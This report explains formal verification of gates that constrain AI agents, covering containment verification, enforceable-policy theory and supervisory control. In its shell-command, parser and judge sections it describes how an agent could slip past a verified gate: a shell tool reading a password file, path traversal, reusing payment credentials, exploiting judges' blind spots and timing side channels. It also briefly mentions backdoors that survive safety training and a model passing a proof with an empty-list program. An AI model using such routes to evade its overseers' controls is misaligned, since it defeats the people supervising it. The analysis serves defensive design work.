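# Using formal verification and total mechanism specifications to constrain autonomous AI systems: promise and limits

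## Formal verification and AI agents: the basic ideas

Formal verification means producing a computer-checkable proof that a system meets its specification in every case its mathematical model allows. A specification is a statement of what the system must or must not do, exact enough to check the system against. The field is decades old, but for most of that time few engineers used it. Donaldson (2026), in *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back*, names successes such as the operating-system kernel seL4 and the compiler CompCert, and attributes the otherwise limited impact mostly to problems of scale. Interest has revived lately, partly because AI systems have become good at writing proofs. People also want proofs about AI systems themselves, since these systems now change files, send messages and move money, often with nobody approving each step.

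Nobody can yet prove that an autonomous AI system behaves well in general. A more modest plan is to put an ordinary program between the system and everything it can affect, and to prove that this program enforces a written rule. Researchers call this program a reference monitor, a containment layer or a policy engine. This report uses "gate" for all of these.

### What an agent is made of

A large language model is a neural network trained on a large amount of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). On its own, it only produces text. It becomes an agent when another program, the harness, reads that text and acts on it. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) describes an arrangement in which the model names a tool in a prescribed text format and the harness executes the call, subject to the permissions the user has granted. The harness then turns the outcome into input for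 the model, as *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) explains, and the loop repeats.

The model never touches a file or a bank account directly. When an agent deletes a database, the model produces a line of text and conventional software, called the harness, carries out the deletion. The harness also determines what the model sees and what it can do, as the survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) points out. This matters because many of the effects are permanent. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of a mistaken medication recommendation and an unauthorised transaction.

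The conventional part can be specified exactly. Suppose the harness accepts a fixed list of actions, called an action interface, and each action has typed fields. A payment, for example, has a recipient and an amount. An engineer can then write the rule "the amount must not exceed the remaining budget", and it has an exact meaning for every request the agent could make.

The same methods are harder to apply to the model, partly because it is hard to know what to prove. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) observes that programs often come with natural specifications, for instance that they finish, while it may be unclear what correctness means for a neural network. Another difficulty is the number of possible inputs, which grows exponentially with their length (*From Transformers to Weighted Automata*, 2026). With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^47 different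 ten-token prompts. In the worst case, a verifier that can only query the model would have to try them all, unless the inputs have some regular structure that a proof can exploit.

Verifiers that look inside a network can do better than that. But according to *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026), the property researchers study most is local robustness, which means that a classifier gives the same answer for every input within a small distance of a chosen example. This is very different from a property like "never sends a customer's address to a stranger". For robots, Luckcuck (2020) recommends in *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* confining learned components to the jobs that need them and using the surrounding architecture to stop their failures from spreading.

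### States, actions and invariants

The basic terms can be illustrated with a small program that sorts a list of numbers only by swapping neighbours that are in the wrong order. The current arrangement of the list is the program's state. A swap is an action, and the change from one arrangement to the next is a transition. Starting from [3, 1, 2], the program swaps 3 and 1 to reach [1, 3, 2], then swaps 3 and 2 to reach [1, 2, 3], and stops because no neighbours are out of order. An AI agent's environment can be described in the same terms. The state includes file contents and account balances, and the actions are tool calls.

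A precondition is what must hold before the program starts, here that the input is a finite list of numbers. A postcondition is what must hold when it finishes, for instance that the numbers are in order. An invariant is a condition that is true at the start and after every step. A useful invariant for the sorting program is that the list contains the same numbers as the original, each the same number of times.

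The proof of that invariant is by induction. The condition holds at the start because the list is the original. A swap moves two numbers without adding or removing any, so if the condition held before the swap, it holds afterwards. It therefore holds after any number of swaps, on a list of any length. The proof does not depend on which swaps happen, or on who picks them and why. Proofs about gates cover every possible agent for the same reason.

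"The program never loses a number" is a safety property, a rule that some bad event never happens. A program that breaks such a rule does so at a definite moment, here the step that loses a number. "The program eventually stops with the list in order" is a liveness property, a rule that some good event eventually happens. Watching a program run for a while can't refute a liveness property, because a sort that hasn't finished may still finish later.

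Proving liveness takes a different argument, usually one about a quantity that keeps shrinking. For sorting, that quantity is the number of pairs, neighbours or not, that are in the wrong order. A list of n numbers has at most n(n−1)/2 such pairs, and swapping two out-of-order neighbours removes exactly one. The program must therefore run out of swaps, and a list with no neighbours out of order is sorted. Unlike the proof of the invariant, this one requires the program to keep swapping while any neighbours are out of order, since a program that sits idle forever keeps the invariant without sorting the list.

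### Tests, runtime checks and proofs

A test runs the program on a chosen input and compares the result with the right answer. For a sorting program, a test might supply [3, 1, 2] and check that the output is [1, 2, 3]. Even a million tests leave nearly all possible lists untried. Donaldson repeats Edsger Dijkstra's remark that testing can reveal bugs but can never establish that none are left. But he also spent a decade working mainly on testing, particularly fuzzing, which feeds programs randomised inputs. He did so because it found real bugs in projects of millions of lines, where he could not get proofs to scale.

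A runtime check examines each run as it happens. A few extra lines at the end of the sorting program, for example, could check the output and report any number smaller than the one before it. Such a check covers every input the program actually receives, though it slows the program somewhat. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) points out that it also detects an error only once a run has triggered it. This hardly matters for a sort, because the caller can discard the bad output, but a payment has to be checked before the money moves.

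A proof covers all the inputs that the model allows, including those nobody will ever try, and it does so before the program has run once. ("Model" here means the mathematical description of the program and its surroundings, not the language model.)

Work on agents combines proofs with runtime checks. The gate is a runtime check that allows or refuses each request, and the proof shows that no request the rule forbids can get through it. With this proof, engineers do not need to predict what the agent will ask for or to have tested the agent on the right prompts.

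### A specification that an empty list satisfies

Suppose the postcondition of the sorting program requires only that the output be in order. A program that discards its input and returns an empty list meets this specification, because an empty list has no two elements in the wrong order. The proof is valid and about one line long.

The standard specification has a second clause. *Certification of Bilateral Patience Sort in Theorema and Rocq* (2026) defines a sorting algorithm as any function f such that, for every list l of natural numbers,

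f(l) is a permutation of l, and f(l) is sorted.

The permutation clause is the invariant from the swapping program, restated as a condition on the result. With both clauses, each input has exactly one acceptable output, and the empty list is acceptable only when the input is empty.

This mistake occurs in practice. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, gave language models formal specifications and asked for programs with proofs that met them. One task was to sort a list and remove duplicates. The specification required a sorted result in which a number x appears exactly when x is in the input and occurs once in the result. A language model answered with a program that always returns the empty list. With nothing in the result, "x is in the result" and "x occurs once in the result" are both false for every x, so the condition holds and the checker accepted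 the proof.

The specification wrongly made the no-duplicates requirement part of the condition for membership, so a program could violate the requirement and still satisfy the specification. A comment in the same file gave a sample input whose correct output had six numbers. Running the program on that input would have revealed the error, even though it had been proved to meet the specification for all inputs.

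Experienced readers also miss weaknesses in specifications. Lahiri describes a specification for finding the common elements of two arrays, which expert reviewers had labelled "strong". It required that an element appear in the result only if it appears in both arrays, and that no element appear twice. The empty list satisfies both requirements, even when the arrays share elements. Changing "only if" to "if and only if" fixes this by requiring the result to include every common element.

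### Finding a proof and checking one

A proof checker reads a proof written in a formal language and confirms that each step follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule. Checking can be long but requires no insight, because the checker can examine each step separately. Finding the proof requires a search, since the rules allow many next steps at every point and most of them don't lead to a proof.

Fermat's Last Theorem illustrates how much more work it takes to write a proof than to check one. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* reports that dozens of agents running its Claude model needed 11 days and about six billion tokens of output to write a computer-checked proof. Checking all 13 million lines from scratch takes just under six hours on 96 processor cores, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*. The gap between finding a proof and checking it is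 even larger, because the agents were following a proof that had taken mathematicians more than 350 years to find.

It follows that the author of a proof need not be trustworthy. Donaldson thinks this is why language models suit the field so well. They can produce invariants and proofs in bulk, and a checker that uses no AI rejects the wrong ones. The reference manual for Lean, a widely used proof system, advises a little more caution. It classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs with deliberately malicious ones, and for high-risk cases it recommends rechecking them where any code that came with them cannot interfere. The manual also distinguishes whether a theorem has a valid proof from what the theorem means. Rechecking addresses only the first, so it would not have caught the program that returned the empty list.

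A few tools come up constantly in this work.

- Lean is a programming language and a proof assistant in one, with a small trusted core, the kernel, that does the checking.
- Rocq, formerly Coq, is another proof assistant, and the one in which the CompCert team wrote their proofs.
- An SMT solver (for "satisfiability modulo theories") searches automatically for values that make a logical formula true, so if it establishes that no values make "the program breaks the rule" true, the rule holds.
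- Dafny is a programming language in which the programmer writes preconditions, postconditions and invariants beside the code, and an SMT solver tries to prove them.

The choice between a proof assistant and a tool like Dafny is largely a trade-off between labour and fragility. Proof assistants can check arguments as intricate as the user cares to write, but somebody has to write them. By Donaldson's figures, the 8,700 lines of C in seL4 needed around 165,000 lines of proof, and redoing the proofs after one new feature took about a person-year. Dafny users avoid much of this work, but a proof that used to work can fail because someone renamed a variable.

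AI is quickly reducing the labour of formal verification. In September 2025, Bursuc and colleagues found that off-the-shelf language models solved 82% of their tasks in Dafny and 27% in Lean. In March 2026, Lean's chief architect, de Moura, reported in *Lean* that a general-purpose AI had converted the compression library zlib to Lean and proved the result correct for every possible input.

### Three questions to keep apart

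Making proofs easier to produce helps show that a program meets its specification. It doesn't show that the mathematical model matches the world the program runs in, or that the specification matches the intent, meaning what the people responsible want, which no document fully records. In *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) call a mismatch with the world the model gap and a mismatch with intent the requirement gap. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) states that verification against a specification can close only the gap between the specification and the program. Part of this distinction is old. Luckcuck quotes the software engineer Barry Boehm, who described verification as asking "Am I building the product right?" and validation as asking "Am I building the right product?"

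The sorting program can go wrong in three separate ways. It may have a bug that drops a number, in which case an attempt to prove it correct will fail and reveal the problem. It may be correct in a model where numbers have no upper limit, but run on a processor whose integers wrap around past a certain size, so that code which compares two numbers by subtracting them puts large ones in the wrong place. Or it may correctly sort from lowest to highest when the user wanted the highest scores first.

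A gate that checks an agent's actions has the same three weaknesses, with more at stake. For example, a rule might limit an agent's spending to 1,000 dollars a day. A proof can show that the gate's code refuses any payment that would take its recorded total over the limit. But the recorded total may not match the money that leaves the account, because that also depends on the bank, retried transactions and exchange rates, none of which appear in the code. The rule also permits a 900-dollar payment to a fraudster, which its author surely did not intend.

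## A mechanism with a defined response to every action

A proof about a spending limit holds for every agent only if the gate has a defined response to every request an agent could send. Suppose a programmer writes one rule for payments within the budget and another for payments over it, but forgets that the amount field can be empty. Neither rule covers a payment with no amount. The gate may crash on such a request, and the rules don't determine whether the harness then drops it or passes it on to the bank.

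A gate without such holes is a total mechanism. Its rules define a result for every state and every possible action, including actions it refuses.

### The definition, and three things it is easily confused with

Moon and Varshney (2026), in *Containment Verification*, make this exact. They describe a gate as a labelled transition system, which has five parts:

T = (S, A, E, s⁰, →)

S is the set of states and s⁰ is the starting state. A is the set of typed actions the AI can issue. E is the set of boundary events, meaning the things the gate can emit towards the outside world. The arrow stands for the list of allowed steps. Each step (s, a, e, s′) means that when the AI issues action a in state s, the gate may emit event e and move to state s′. The system is total if

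for every state s and every action a, there is at least one pair (e, s′) such that (s, a, e, s′) is an allowed step.

"At least one" allows a gate to have several possible responses to an action, whereas a deterministic gate has exactly one. A refusal is also a step, in which the gate emits a "no effect" event and continues running. Because every step has an event, a rule can govern what the gate emits as well as what it writes in its own records.

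The idea is much older than language models. Lynch and Tuttle (1988), in *An Introduction to Input/Output Automata*, required their machines to be "input-enabled", meaning that every input is possible in every state. One of their examples is a candy machine with two buttons. The machine can't stop a customer from pressing a button, and a second press before any candy comes out replaces the first choice. Lynch and Tuttle allowed a specification either to let the machine do anything after a bad input or to require it to detect the input and return an error message. With the first option, a theorem about the machine holds only if its surroundings behave correctly. A gate's surroundings include the agent, which can't be assumed to behave correctly, so a gate needs the error message.

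Totality is a weak property on its own. Another of Lynch and Tuttle's candy machines accepts every button press and never dispenses any candy. A gate that approves everything is total, and so is one that refuses everything. A total specification can therefore still be incomplete, in the sense that it leaves out something people care about. (Some engineers use "complete" to mean only that a specification covers every input.) A programmer can check totality by going through the cases, but no such list exists for what people care about.

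A total mechanism also differs from a rule that a model has learned or been told to follow. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) describes customer-service tests in which the company's policy exists only as a document for the model to read. The booking tool executes any well-formed request, so compliance depends on the model applying every relevant rule before every change it makes. Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, measured compliance in a simulated airline. Of the 353 calls in which their agent changed something, 234 (66.3%) broke the policy. The figure falls to 36.8% on a more lenient reading of the rule about customer confirmation. Better training would presumably lower both numbers, but a trained rule is only a tendency, so nobody can look up how the model will respond to a particular request.

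Economists use "mechanism" in another sense. In mechanism design, they choose the rules of an auction or a vote so that people pursuing their own interests produce a good result. For instance, in a sealed-bid auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid, bidders do best by bidding what the item is worth to them. The result depends on bidders having interests and acting on them sensibly, whereas a gate makes some effects unavailable whether or not the agent wants anything.

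### A refund gate

For example, a gate could let a customer-service agent issue refunds totaling up to 500 dollars. Its state is a single number, the recorded total t, which starts at 0. The agent can request Refund(x) for any integer x, and the gate has two rules for such requests.

- If t + x ≤ 500, the gate emits the event Pay(x), and the recorded total becomes t + x.
- If t + x > 500, the gate emits NoEffect, and the recorded total stays at t.

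Any other request also produces NoEffect. For any integers t and x, exactly one of the two conditions holds, so the gate is total and deterministic.

The invariant is that the recorded total never exceeds 500. The proof is by induction on the number of requests. At the start the total is 0, which is at most 500. Suppose the total t is at most 500 before a request that would add x. The gate accepts the request only if t + x is at most 500, so if it accepts, the new total is within the limit. If the gate refuses, the total doesn't change. The total is therefore at most 500 after any number of requests.

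Suppose the agent has already issued refunds of 300 and 120 dollars, so the recorded total is 420. A request for 90 would bring the total to 510, so the gate rejects it. The total stays at 420, so a request for 80 passes and brings it to 500. After that, the gate rejects any further refund.

The proof treats x as an unknown, so it covers every agent, just as the sorting proof covered every choice of swaps. The rule has a flaw, but the proof doesn't depend on it or reveal it.

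Commercial gates of this kind exist. Customers of Amazon's cloud service can write rules in a policy language called Cedar. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* gives an example in English that lets only a user named John issue refunds, each of 500 dollars or less. The formal version requires the amount to be below 500, so it would refuse a refund of exactly 500. More importantly, unlike the refund gate above, the rule cannot check a running total, because the only context available to it is the input to the current call, according to AWS's *policy schema constraints*. John could refund 499 dollars a hundred times, and each refund would comply.

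### The containment theorem

The refund gate is small enough to prove safe in half a page. Moon and Varshney's method, containment verification, extends the same kind of proof to agent frameworks, which are real software with queues, logs and error handling. They compare it to the control rods of a nuclear reactor, which drop under gravity when operators lose active control, whatever has gone wrong with the reactor.

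Moon and Varshney represent the AI in Dafny as a method with no body. The declaration specifies only that the result has type Action, so when the verifier reaches the line where the gate receives an action, it may assume nothing else about the value. Verification researchers call this "havoc". The SMT solver that Dafny uses, typically Z3, treats the action as an unknown, as the induction above did with x, instead of trying the actions one at a time.

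In the theorem, the AI is an "oracle", meaning any function that takes the history so far and returns an action. This includes agents that remember everything and agents that behave perfectly for ten thousand steps before misbehaving. It also covers agents that choose at random, because fixing the outcomes of their random draws in advance leaves an ordinary function.

A policy is a condition Π(s, a, e, s′) that each step meets or breaks. For the refund gate, Π could require the recorded total in s′ to be at most 500. A policy can also constrain the action and the event, so it could require the gate to emit Pay(x) only in response to Refund(x).

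The method uses two transition systems with the same set of actions. The abstract model T_M is a short description of safe behaviour, and the concrete system T_I describes how the program operates. Suppose the real refund program stores a list of past refunds and adds them up whenever a request arrives, instead of keeping a running total. To connect the two systems, the prover defines a relation R that pairs each abstract state with the concrete states it stands for, and a relation Q that does the same for events. Here R pairs the total t with every list whose entries add up to t, while Q pairs Pay(x) with an actual transfer of x dollars and NoEffect with an error message.

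The concrete system refines the abstract one if it meets three conditions.

- **(R1)** The two starting states are related by R. In the example, the empty list adds up to 0.
- **(R2)** Whenever two states are related and the concrete system takes a step, the abstract model can take a step with the same action, such that the two events are related by Q and the two new states by R. If the program transfers 80 dollars and adds 80 to its list, the abstract gate can emit Pay(80) and raise its total by 80.
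- **(R3)** For every such pair of steps, if the abstract step meets the abstract policy Π_M, then the concrete step meets the concrete policy Π_I. If t is at most 500 and the list adds up to t, then the list adds up to at most 500.

A bug makes one of these conditions fail. Suppose the programmer compares x with 500 and forgets to add the earlier refunds. With 420 dollars on the list, the code approves a request for 90. The abstract gate can only refuse Refund(90) at 420, so the concrete step has no matching abstract step and R2 fails. Dafny would reject the proof.

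The soundness theorem can now be stated. Let T_M and T_I be total transition systems with the same actions, and assume two things:

- **(A1)** for every sequence of actions, every step of T_M meets Π_M;
- **(A2)** T_I refines T_M, as defined by R1 to R3.

Then, for every oracle, every step of T_I meets Π_I.

The proof takes an arbitrary oracle and an arbitrary run of the concrete system that the oracle could produce. By R1, the starting states match. By R2, the first concrete step has an abstract partner with the same action, and the states after it also match, so R2 applies to the second step, then to the third, and so on. This gives a run of the abstract model with exactly the actions the oracle chose. A1 covers every sequence of actions, so each step of this abstract run meets Π_M. By R3, each concrete step therefore meets Π_I.

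The mathematics is not deep, and the general technique is old. Lynch and Tuttle already used mappings between detailed and abstract machines to carry correctness from one to the other. They did their proofs by hand and thought a computer might be able to check some of them. The hard part is establishing A1 and A2 for a particular program, and Moon and Varshney used Dafny for this.

The proof does not use totality, but the requirement prevents gaps in the model. If the concrete model had no step for a payment with an empty amount, no run would contain that action followed by a response, and the theorem would hold vacuously for that case. The real program would still do something when the request arrived. Requiring a step for every action forces whoever writes the model to decide what the program should do in each case.

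The theorem concerns safety only. If the abstract model may refuse any request it likes, a program that refuses everything refines it perfectly well.

### The proof for PocketFlow

Moon and Varshney applied the theorem to PocketFlow, an agent framework of about 100 lines. A PocketFlow program is a graph whose nodes are pieces of work, such as asking a language model what to do next or reading a document. Each node finishes by emitting a label, and the framework follows the edge with that label to the next node. They chose a small framework because it exposes this loop, and larger frameworks such as LangChain have a similar one at their centre.

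The verified interface has four action types. The policy restricts what the gate may emit in response:

- it may read a file only if the path lies under a configured workspace folder;
- it may call a tool only if the tool is on a list of allowed tools;
- it may take a further step only while the agent is within a fixed limit on steps.

The gate responds to a forbidden request with a no-effect event. Since it records only what it permits, three invariants hold in every run: all recorded reads are inside the workspace, all recorded tool calls are to allowed tools, and the step count never exceeds its maximum. The proof has the same structure as the one for the refund gate, with more cases.

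The formal version of the first invariant requires each recorded path to start with the workspace folder's path. This confines the agent to the folder only if the program has already resolved each path to its true location, which the formula does not require. Otherwise, "/work/../secrets" satisfies the rule because it starts with "/work", even though it leads outside that folder.

Moon and Varshney verified two PocketFlow programs, an agent that reads files and one that retrieves documents to answer questions. Dafny accepted every final proof and took 1.2 to 2.5 seconds to check each dispatch path, which is a route that control takes through the graph. Language models wrote the specifications and proofs, and part of the policy in one variant turned out to be vacuous. Dafny then compiled the verified source to Python. In tests that mixed permitted and forbidden actions, the Python program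 recorded only permitted ones.

To Moon and Varshney's knowledge, this is the first such proof for an agent framework, though the framework is very small. They leave open whether the method scales to interfaces with dozens of action types and more complicated routing, since each further type of action adds cases. The short checking times suggest that the solver won't be the first obstacle, but somebody still has to describe each action and its effects correctly.

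### Does the guarantee weaken as models improve?

Most evidence about the safety of an AI system concerns a particular model and may not carry over to a more capable one. Moon and Varshney cite experiments in which models kept deliberately planted hidden behaviour through safety training. They argue that containment verification doesn't have this problem. Guaranteed Safe AI Seminars' *Containment Verification*, which announces a talk by Moon, states that the proof applies to narrow, general and superintelligent systems, whether aligned or adversarial.

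The argument can be set out in four premises.

1. The code of the interface fixes the set of possible actions, whichever model someone connects to it.
2. The only thing that reaches the gate from the model is a sequence of actions from that set.
3. The gate obeys the policy on every such sequence.
4. The agent has no way to affect the world except through the gate.

It follows that no agent, however capable, can have an effect that breaks the policy.

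Because the argument is valid, greater capability can undermine it only by making a premise false. It can't directly falsify the first premise, because a model doesn't gain new action types by becoming more intelligent. But people may well add them, since a company that buys a better model usually wants it to do more, and each new action requires a new proof.

The second premise depends on a parser, code that turns the model's text into a typed action. Moon and Varshney claim enforcement "for every possible AI output" in their abstract, but their theorem applies only after the parser has produced an action. They trust the parser and a little connecting code to output only values of the type Action. This is a modest assumption, since any value of that type will do. But if carefully written text could trigger a memory bug in the parser, it could bypass the theorem's guarantee.

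The third premise is the theorem, together with the assumption that the running program behaves like the concrete model. Here the guarantee does hold regardless of the agent's capability, because the proof covers every sequence of actions a cleverer agent could choose. Other researchers have obtained guarantees of this form with different tools. *PerMIT* (2026), a system for protecting the long-term memory of agents, comes with Lean theorems that hold for arbitrary agent strategies and independently chosen attacks. The paper adds that Lean's checker certifies the theorems about the model, but not that a deployed harness matches the model.

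The argument is most vulnerable at its fourth premise, effect exclusivity. Moon and Varshney acknowledge that bugs in the operating system or the hardware could let an agent around the gate, and they recommend running it inside a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the damage. They also maintain that the match between the model and the running system is a property of ordinary code and "does not weaken with model capability". They are right that a more capable agent doesn't create new holes in a fixed program, but it is better at finding the existing ones. Moon and Varshney mention a flaw in the Linux kernel that went unnoticed for nearly a decade. If nothing bypasses the gate, the policy holds even for a superintelligent agent, but how confident one should be that nothing bypasses it depends on the agent.

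Even without a bypass, the conclusion covers only effects that break the policy, and a more capable agent may do more harm without breaking it. If "send message" is a permitted action, a gate can check the recipient, but a persuasive lie and a helpful answer can be the same action with different text. Moon and Varshney place truthfulness and manipulation outside the scope of their method for this reason. They rank safety methods by the range of situations each can cover, with testing at the bottom, training above it, and containment verification at the top as the only "universal" one. The ranking is fair for harms that come from forbidden actions, but when the harm comes from what an agent writes, training has at least some influence and a gate of this kind has none.

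Limited experimental evidence suggests that a gate's effect carries over between models. Yu and colleagues applied the rules they had compiled for one agent's airline gate to an unrelated model, Llama-3.3-70B. The share of its state-changing calls that broke the policy fell from 86.9% to 7.1%, though the second figure comes from only 28 calls, two of which broke the policy. Those two violations are consistent with the theorem, since a gate enforces only the rules it has, and these rules did not capture every clause of the airline's policy.

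### What a shell command does to the proof

All of this assumes that the actions in the interface are narrow. Suppose the developers of a file-reading agent add a tool called "shell", which runs any command the agent writes, to the list of allowed tools. If the agent uses the read action to open a password file outside its workspace, the gate blocks it. But if the agent calls the shell tool with a command that prints the same file, the gate allows the call because "shell" is on the list.

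Every invariant still holds. All the recorded reads are inside the workspace, because the gate recorded this read as a tool call. The tool was on the list, and the step count is within its limit. Dafny would still accept the proof, even though the agent has the passwords. The refund gate fails in the same way if the agent has a shell and can find the login details for the payment provider. The agent can then order a transfer of 10,000 dollars from the command line while the recorded total stays at 0.

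The proof does not help, and the reason depends on how one describes the shell. If the only modelled event is "a shell command ran", the policy holds but is far too coarse to exclude anything people worry about. If reading a file counts as a separate effect, the agent has produced an effect that the gate never represented, and effect exclusivity is false. Moon and Varshney write that a general shell "collapses the guarantee onto the primitive".

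Having the gate read each command before running it would only partly solve this. The gate could block a command that prints the password file, but a command can also run a script that the agent wrote earlier, or decode its real instructions as it runs. No program can decide, for every possible command, whether running it would ever open a forbidden file. This follows from Alan Turing's proof that no program can decide, for every program, whether it halts. The gate can still be safe if it refuses every command it can't analyse, but then it refuses many of the commands that make a shell useful.

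The other repair is to replace the shell with specific actions, such as "list the files in this folder" or "run the tests". Moon and Varshney conclude that, generally, the strength of the guarantee depends on how narrow an interface the framework's author chooses. But even an action that takes no arguments, such as "run the tests", can be as broad as a shell if the agent can also edit the test files, because it can put any program in them. Coding agents need to write code and then run it, so for them a proof about the gate has to rest on a sandbox that confines whatever the code does. Moon and Varshney count ordinary sandboxes among the parts that people have tested and audited but not proved.

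## Which rules can be enforced from outside an agent

Even when every action is narrow, a gate can't enforce some rules. Its decisions can depend only on the requests made so far, and it controls only part of what happens next. Computer scientists worked out the consequences of these limits long before language models existed, and most of their results apply directly to gates.

### Monitors that can only halt a program

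Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, studied monitors that watch a program's steps and halt it when it is about to break a rule. Firewalls and most operating-system protections work this way. Schneider proved that such monitors can enforce only safety properties.

The proof starts from what a monitor can observe. Call one run of a program, finite or infinite, an execution. The monitor sees a single execution, so the rule must judge each execution by itself, without reference to what the program would have done in other circumstances. The monitor also can't see the future. Suppose the steps so far break the rule, but a later step could put things right. The program might stop before taking that step, so the monitor can't let it get this far. An execution that breaks the rule must therefore still break it however it continues. Finally, the monitor has to step in at some definite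 moment, so every violation must show up after finitely many steps. Together, these conditions amount to the following:

if an execution σ breaks the rule, then for some number i, every execution that begins with the first i steps of σ also breaks it.

This is the formal definition of a safety property. Schneider's example is the rule that a program must not send a message after reading a file. The monitor needs two states, "no file read" and "file read". In the first state it allows everything. When the program reads a file, the monitor moves to the second state, where it allows everything except sending. Schneider warns that the monitor captures the intended rule only if it recognises every way of sending a message, which is the same condition as effect exclusivity.

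A gate usually refuses a request and lets the agent continue instead of halting it. Schneider found that monitors that can do either enforce the same set of rules as monitors that can only halt. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, proves a matching result for gates on agents' tool calls. A gate can enforce a rule exactly when the rule is a safety property, at least one run obeys it, and a program can compute whether the actions so far comply. Enforceable rules include a daily cap on transfers to each recipient and a ban on sending anything after the user revokes access.

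In the strict sense used here, a gate enforces a rule if it is both sound (it lets nothing forbidden through) and transparent (it never interferes with a compliant agent). A gate that refuses everything is sound, but it isn't transparent unless the rule forbids every action.

A monitor can't enforce some safety properties. "Nobody waits more than 30 seconds for a file" is a safety property, because a wait of 31 seconds is a definite violation, but a monitor can't enforce it because it can't stop time from passing. If the limit is 30 program steps instead, the monitor can enforce it by halting the program before the thirty-first.

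### Monitors that hold actions back

Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005), in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, described a more powerful monitor, the edit automaton, which can suppress a program's actions or insert its own. One of their examples is the rule that a program that does anything must eventually perform an audit. This is a liveness property, since an audit could always come later. If a monitor that can only halt does so at the program's first action, it blocks programs that were going to audit, but if it lets the program continue, the audit may never come.

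An edit automaton holds back each action while letting the program continue as if the action had run. If the program issues read, write and audit, the automaton holds the first two until the audit arrives, then releases all three. If the audit never comes, the automaton emits nothing, and an empty execution obeys the rule.

The method needs moments at which everything held back forms a compliant sequence. Ligatti and colleagues proved that it works for infinite renewal properties, in which an infinite execution obeys the rule exactly when infinitely many of its finite beginnings do. These include all safety properties and some liveness properties, but not the rule that a program must eventually close every file it opens. A program that always opens the next file before closing the last one obeys this rule, but at least one file is open at any time, so the automaton could never release anything.

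For agents, the bigger problem is that many actions can't wait. As Ligatti and colleagues point out, a monitor can't pretend to send an email, wait for the reply and then decide whether to send it. Ray uses the rule "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation" to prove that gates are strictly weaker than edit automata. An edit automaton holds the payment until the confirmation arrives. Ray's gate must allow or block the payment immediately. It can't recall a payment if no confirmation follows, and refusing one could obstruct an agent that was about to confirm.

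Engineers can sometimes avoid this by changing the interface. If "pay" only creates a draft and "confirm" moves the money, the rule becomes "no money moves without a confirmation". That is a safety property, and an ordinary gate can enforce it.

### Events that nobody asked for

A gate can refuse what the agent requests, but it can't refuse a customer's reply or a server failure. Ramadge and Wonham (1989), in *The Control of Discrete Event Systems*, treat this problem for factories and communication networks. They divide events into those that a supervisor can block and those it can't, such as a machine breaking down. Let L be the set of event sequences that can physically happen, and K the non-empty set of sequences that the rule allows, including all their beginnings. A supervisor can hold the system to exactly K if and only if

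whenever s is in K, u is an event the supervisor can't block, and s followed by u is in L, then s followed by u is also in K.

In other words, unblockable events must never lead out of the permitted set. Their example is a cat and a mouse in a maze of five rooms, with separate doors for each animal. The supervisor must keep the animals from ever being in the same room, and it can shut every door except a cat door between rooms 1 and 3. If the cat is in room 1 and the mouse is in room 3, they are still apart, but the supervisor can't stop the cat from walking through that door. It must therefore prevent this arrangement too.

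Keeping both animals shut in their starting rooms would also work, so Ramadge and Wonham looked for the supervisor that restricts the animals least. They proved that a largest enforceable part of K always exists, though it may be empty. When the system has finitely many states, an algorithm can find it. For a rule that only forbids certain states, the algorithm first deletes those states. It then deletes any state from which an unblockable event leads to a deleted one, and repeats this step until there are no more to delete. If it deletes the starting state, no supervisor can enforce the rule.

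The refund gate from the previous section shows the effect on an agent. Suppose the payment provider may add a fee of up to 5 dollars after each refund, and the rule limits the total cost, including fees, to 500 dollars. At a total of 420 dollars, the old gate would approve a refund of 80, and the fee could bring the total to 505. Since the gate can't block the fee, it must leave 5 dollars to cover it, so it can approve a refund of at most 75. If the fee had no upper limit, the gate would have to refuse every refund.

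*Certified Execution Harness for Agentic AI* (2026) applies this theory to language-model agents. The supervisor can block tool calls, outgoing messages and memory writes, but not tool outcomes, human decisions or incoming messages. It must also be "nonblocking", meaning it always leaves the agent some way to finish its task. The paper proves exactly when such a supervisor exists and constructs the least restrictive one.

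### Helpfulness, secrecy and truth

Allowing an agent to finish a task doesn't make it do so. Schneider describes a monitor that, once a seller has taken a payment, blocks every action except delivering the service. The seller can still do nothing. Similarly, a gate could send a customer a standard apology if the agent hasn't replied after 50 steps, but only the agent can supply a good answer.

A monitor also can't enforce secrecy exactly, but for a different reason. Suppose an agent reads an employee's salary, then books a meeting at nine o'clock if the salary is above 100,000 dollars and at ten o'clock otherwise. Anyone who knows this pattern can tell from the calendar whether the salary is above 100,000 dollars. The leak appears only when runs with different salaries are compared, and a monitor sees only one run, which contains an ordinary booking. Schneider notes that monitors meant to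 prevent leaks enforce a stricter rule instead, such as a ban on all outgoing actions after the agent has read a secret. Such a ban also stops the agent from booking harmless meetings.

Refusing more requests can never violate a safety property, but it can leak secret information. If a gate refused nine o'clock meetings only for highly paid employees, the refusals would reveal which employees were highly paid.

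Each false message is a definite violation of the rule "never tell a customer anything false", but a gate can enforce the rule only if it can identify false messages. Ray separates this difficulty from the theory of enforcement by treating such judgements as inputs. Given an infallible judgement of whether an email contains personal data, the gate can enforce a rule about personal data. In practice the judge is another model, and the guarantee becomes statistical. For instance, if a judge misses 1% of violations, independently each time, an agent that attempts 100 violations will get at least one through with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. An agent that learns which violations the judge misses will succeed more often. Manipulation is even harder to judge than falsehood, because a message can manipulate its reader using only true statements.

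### Why filters for harmful text can fail

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that for some language models, no efficient filter is good enough. Their main theorem covers filters that read prompts and run much faster than the model they protect. It assumes the existence of time-lock puzzles, which anyone can create quickly but nobody can solve without a set amount of computation.

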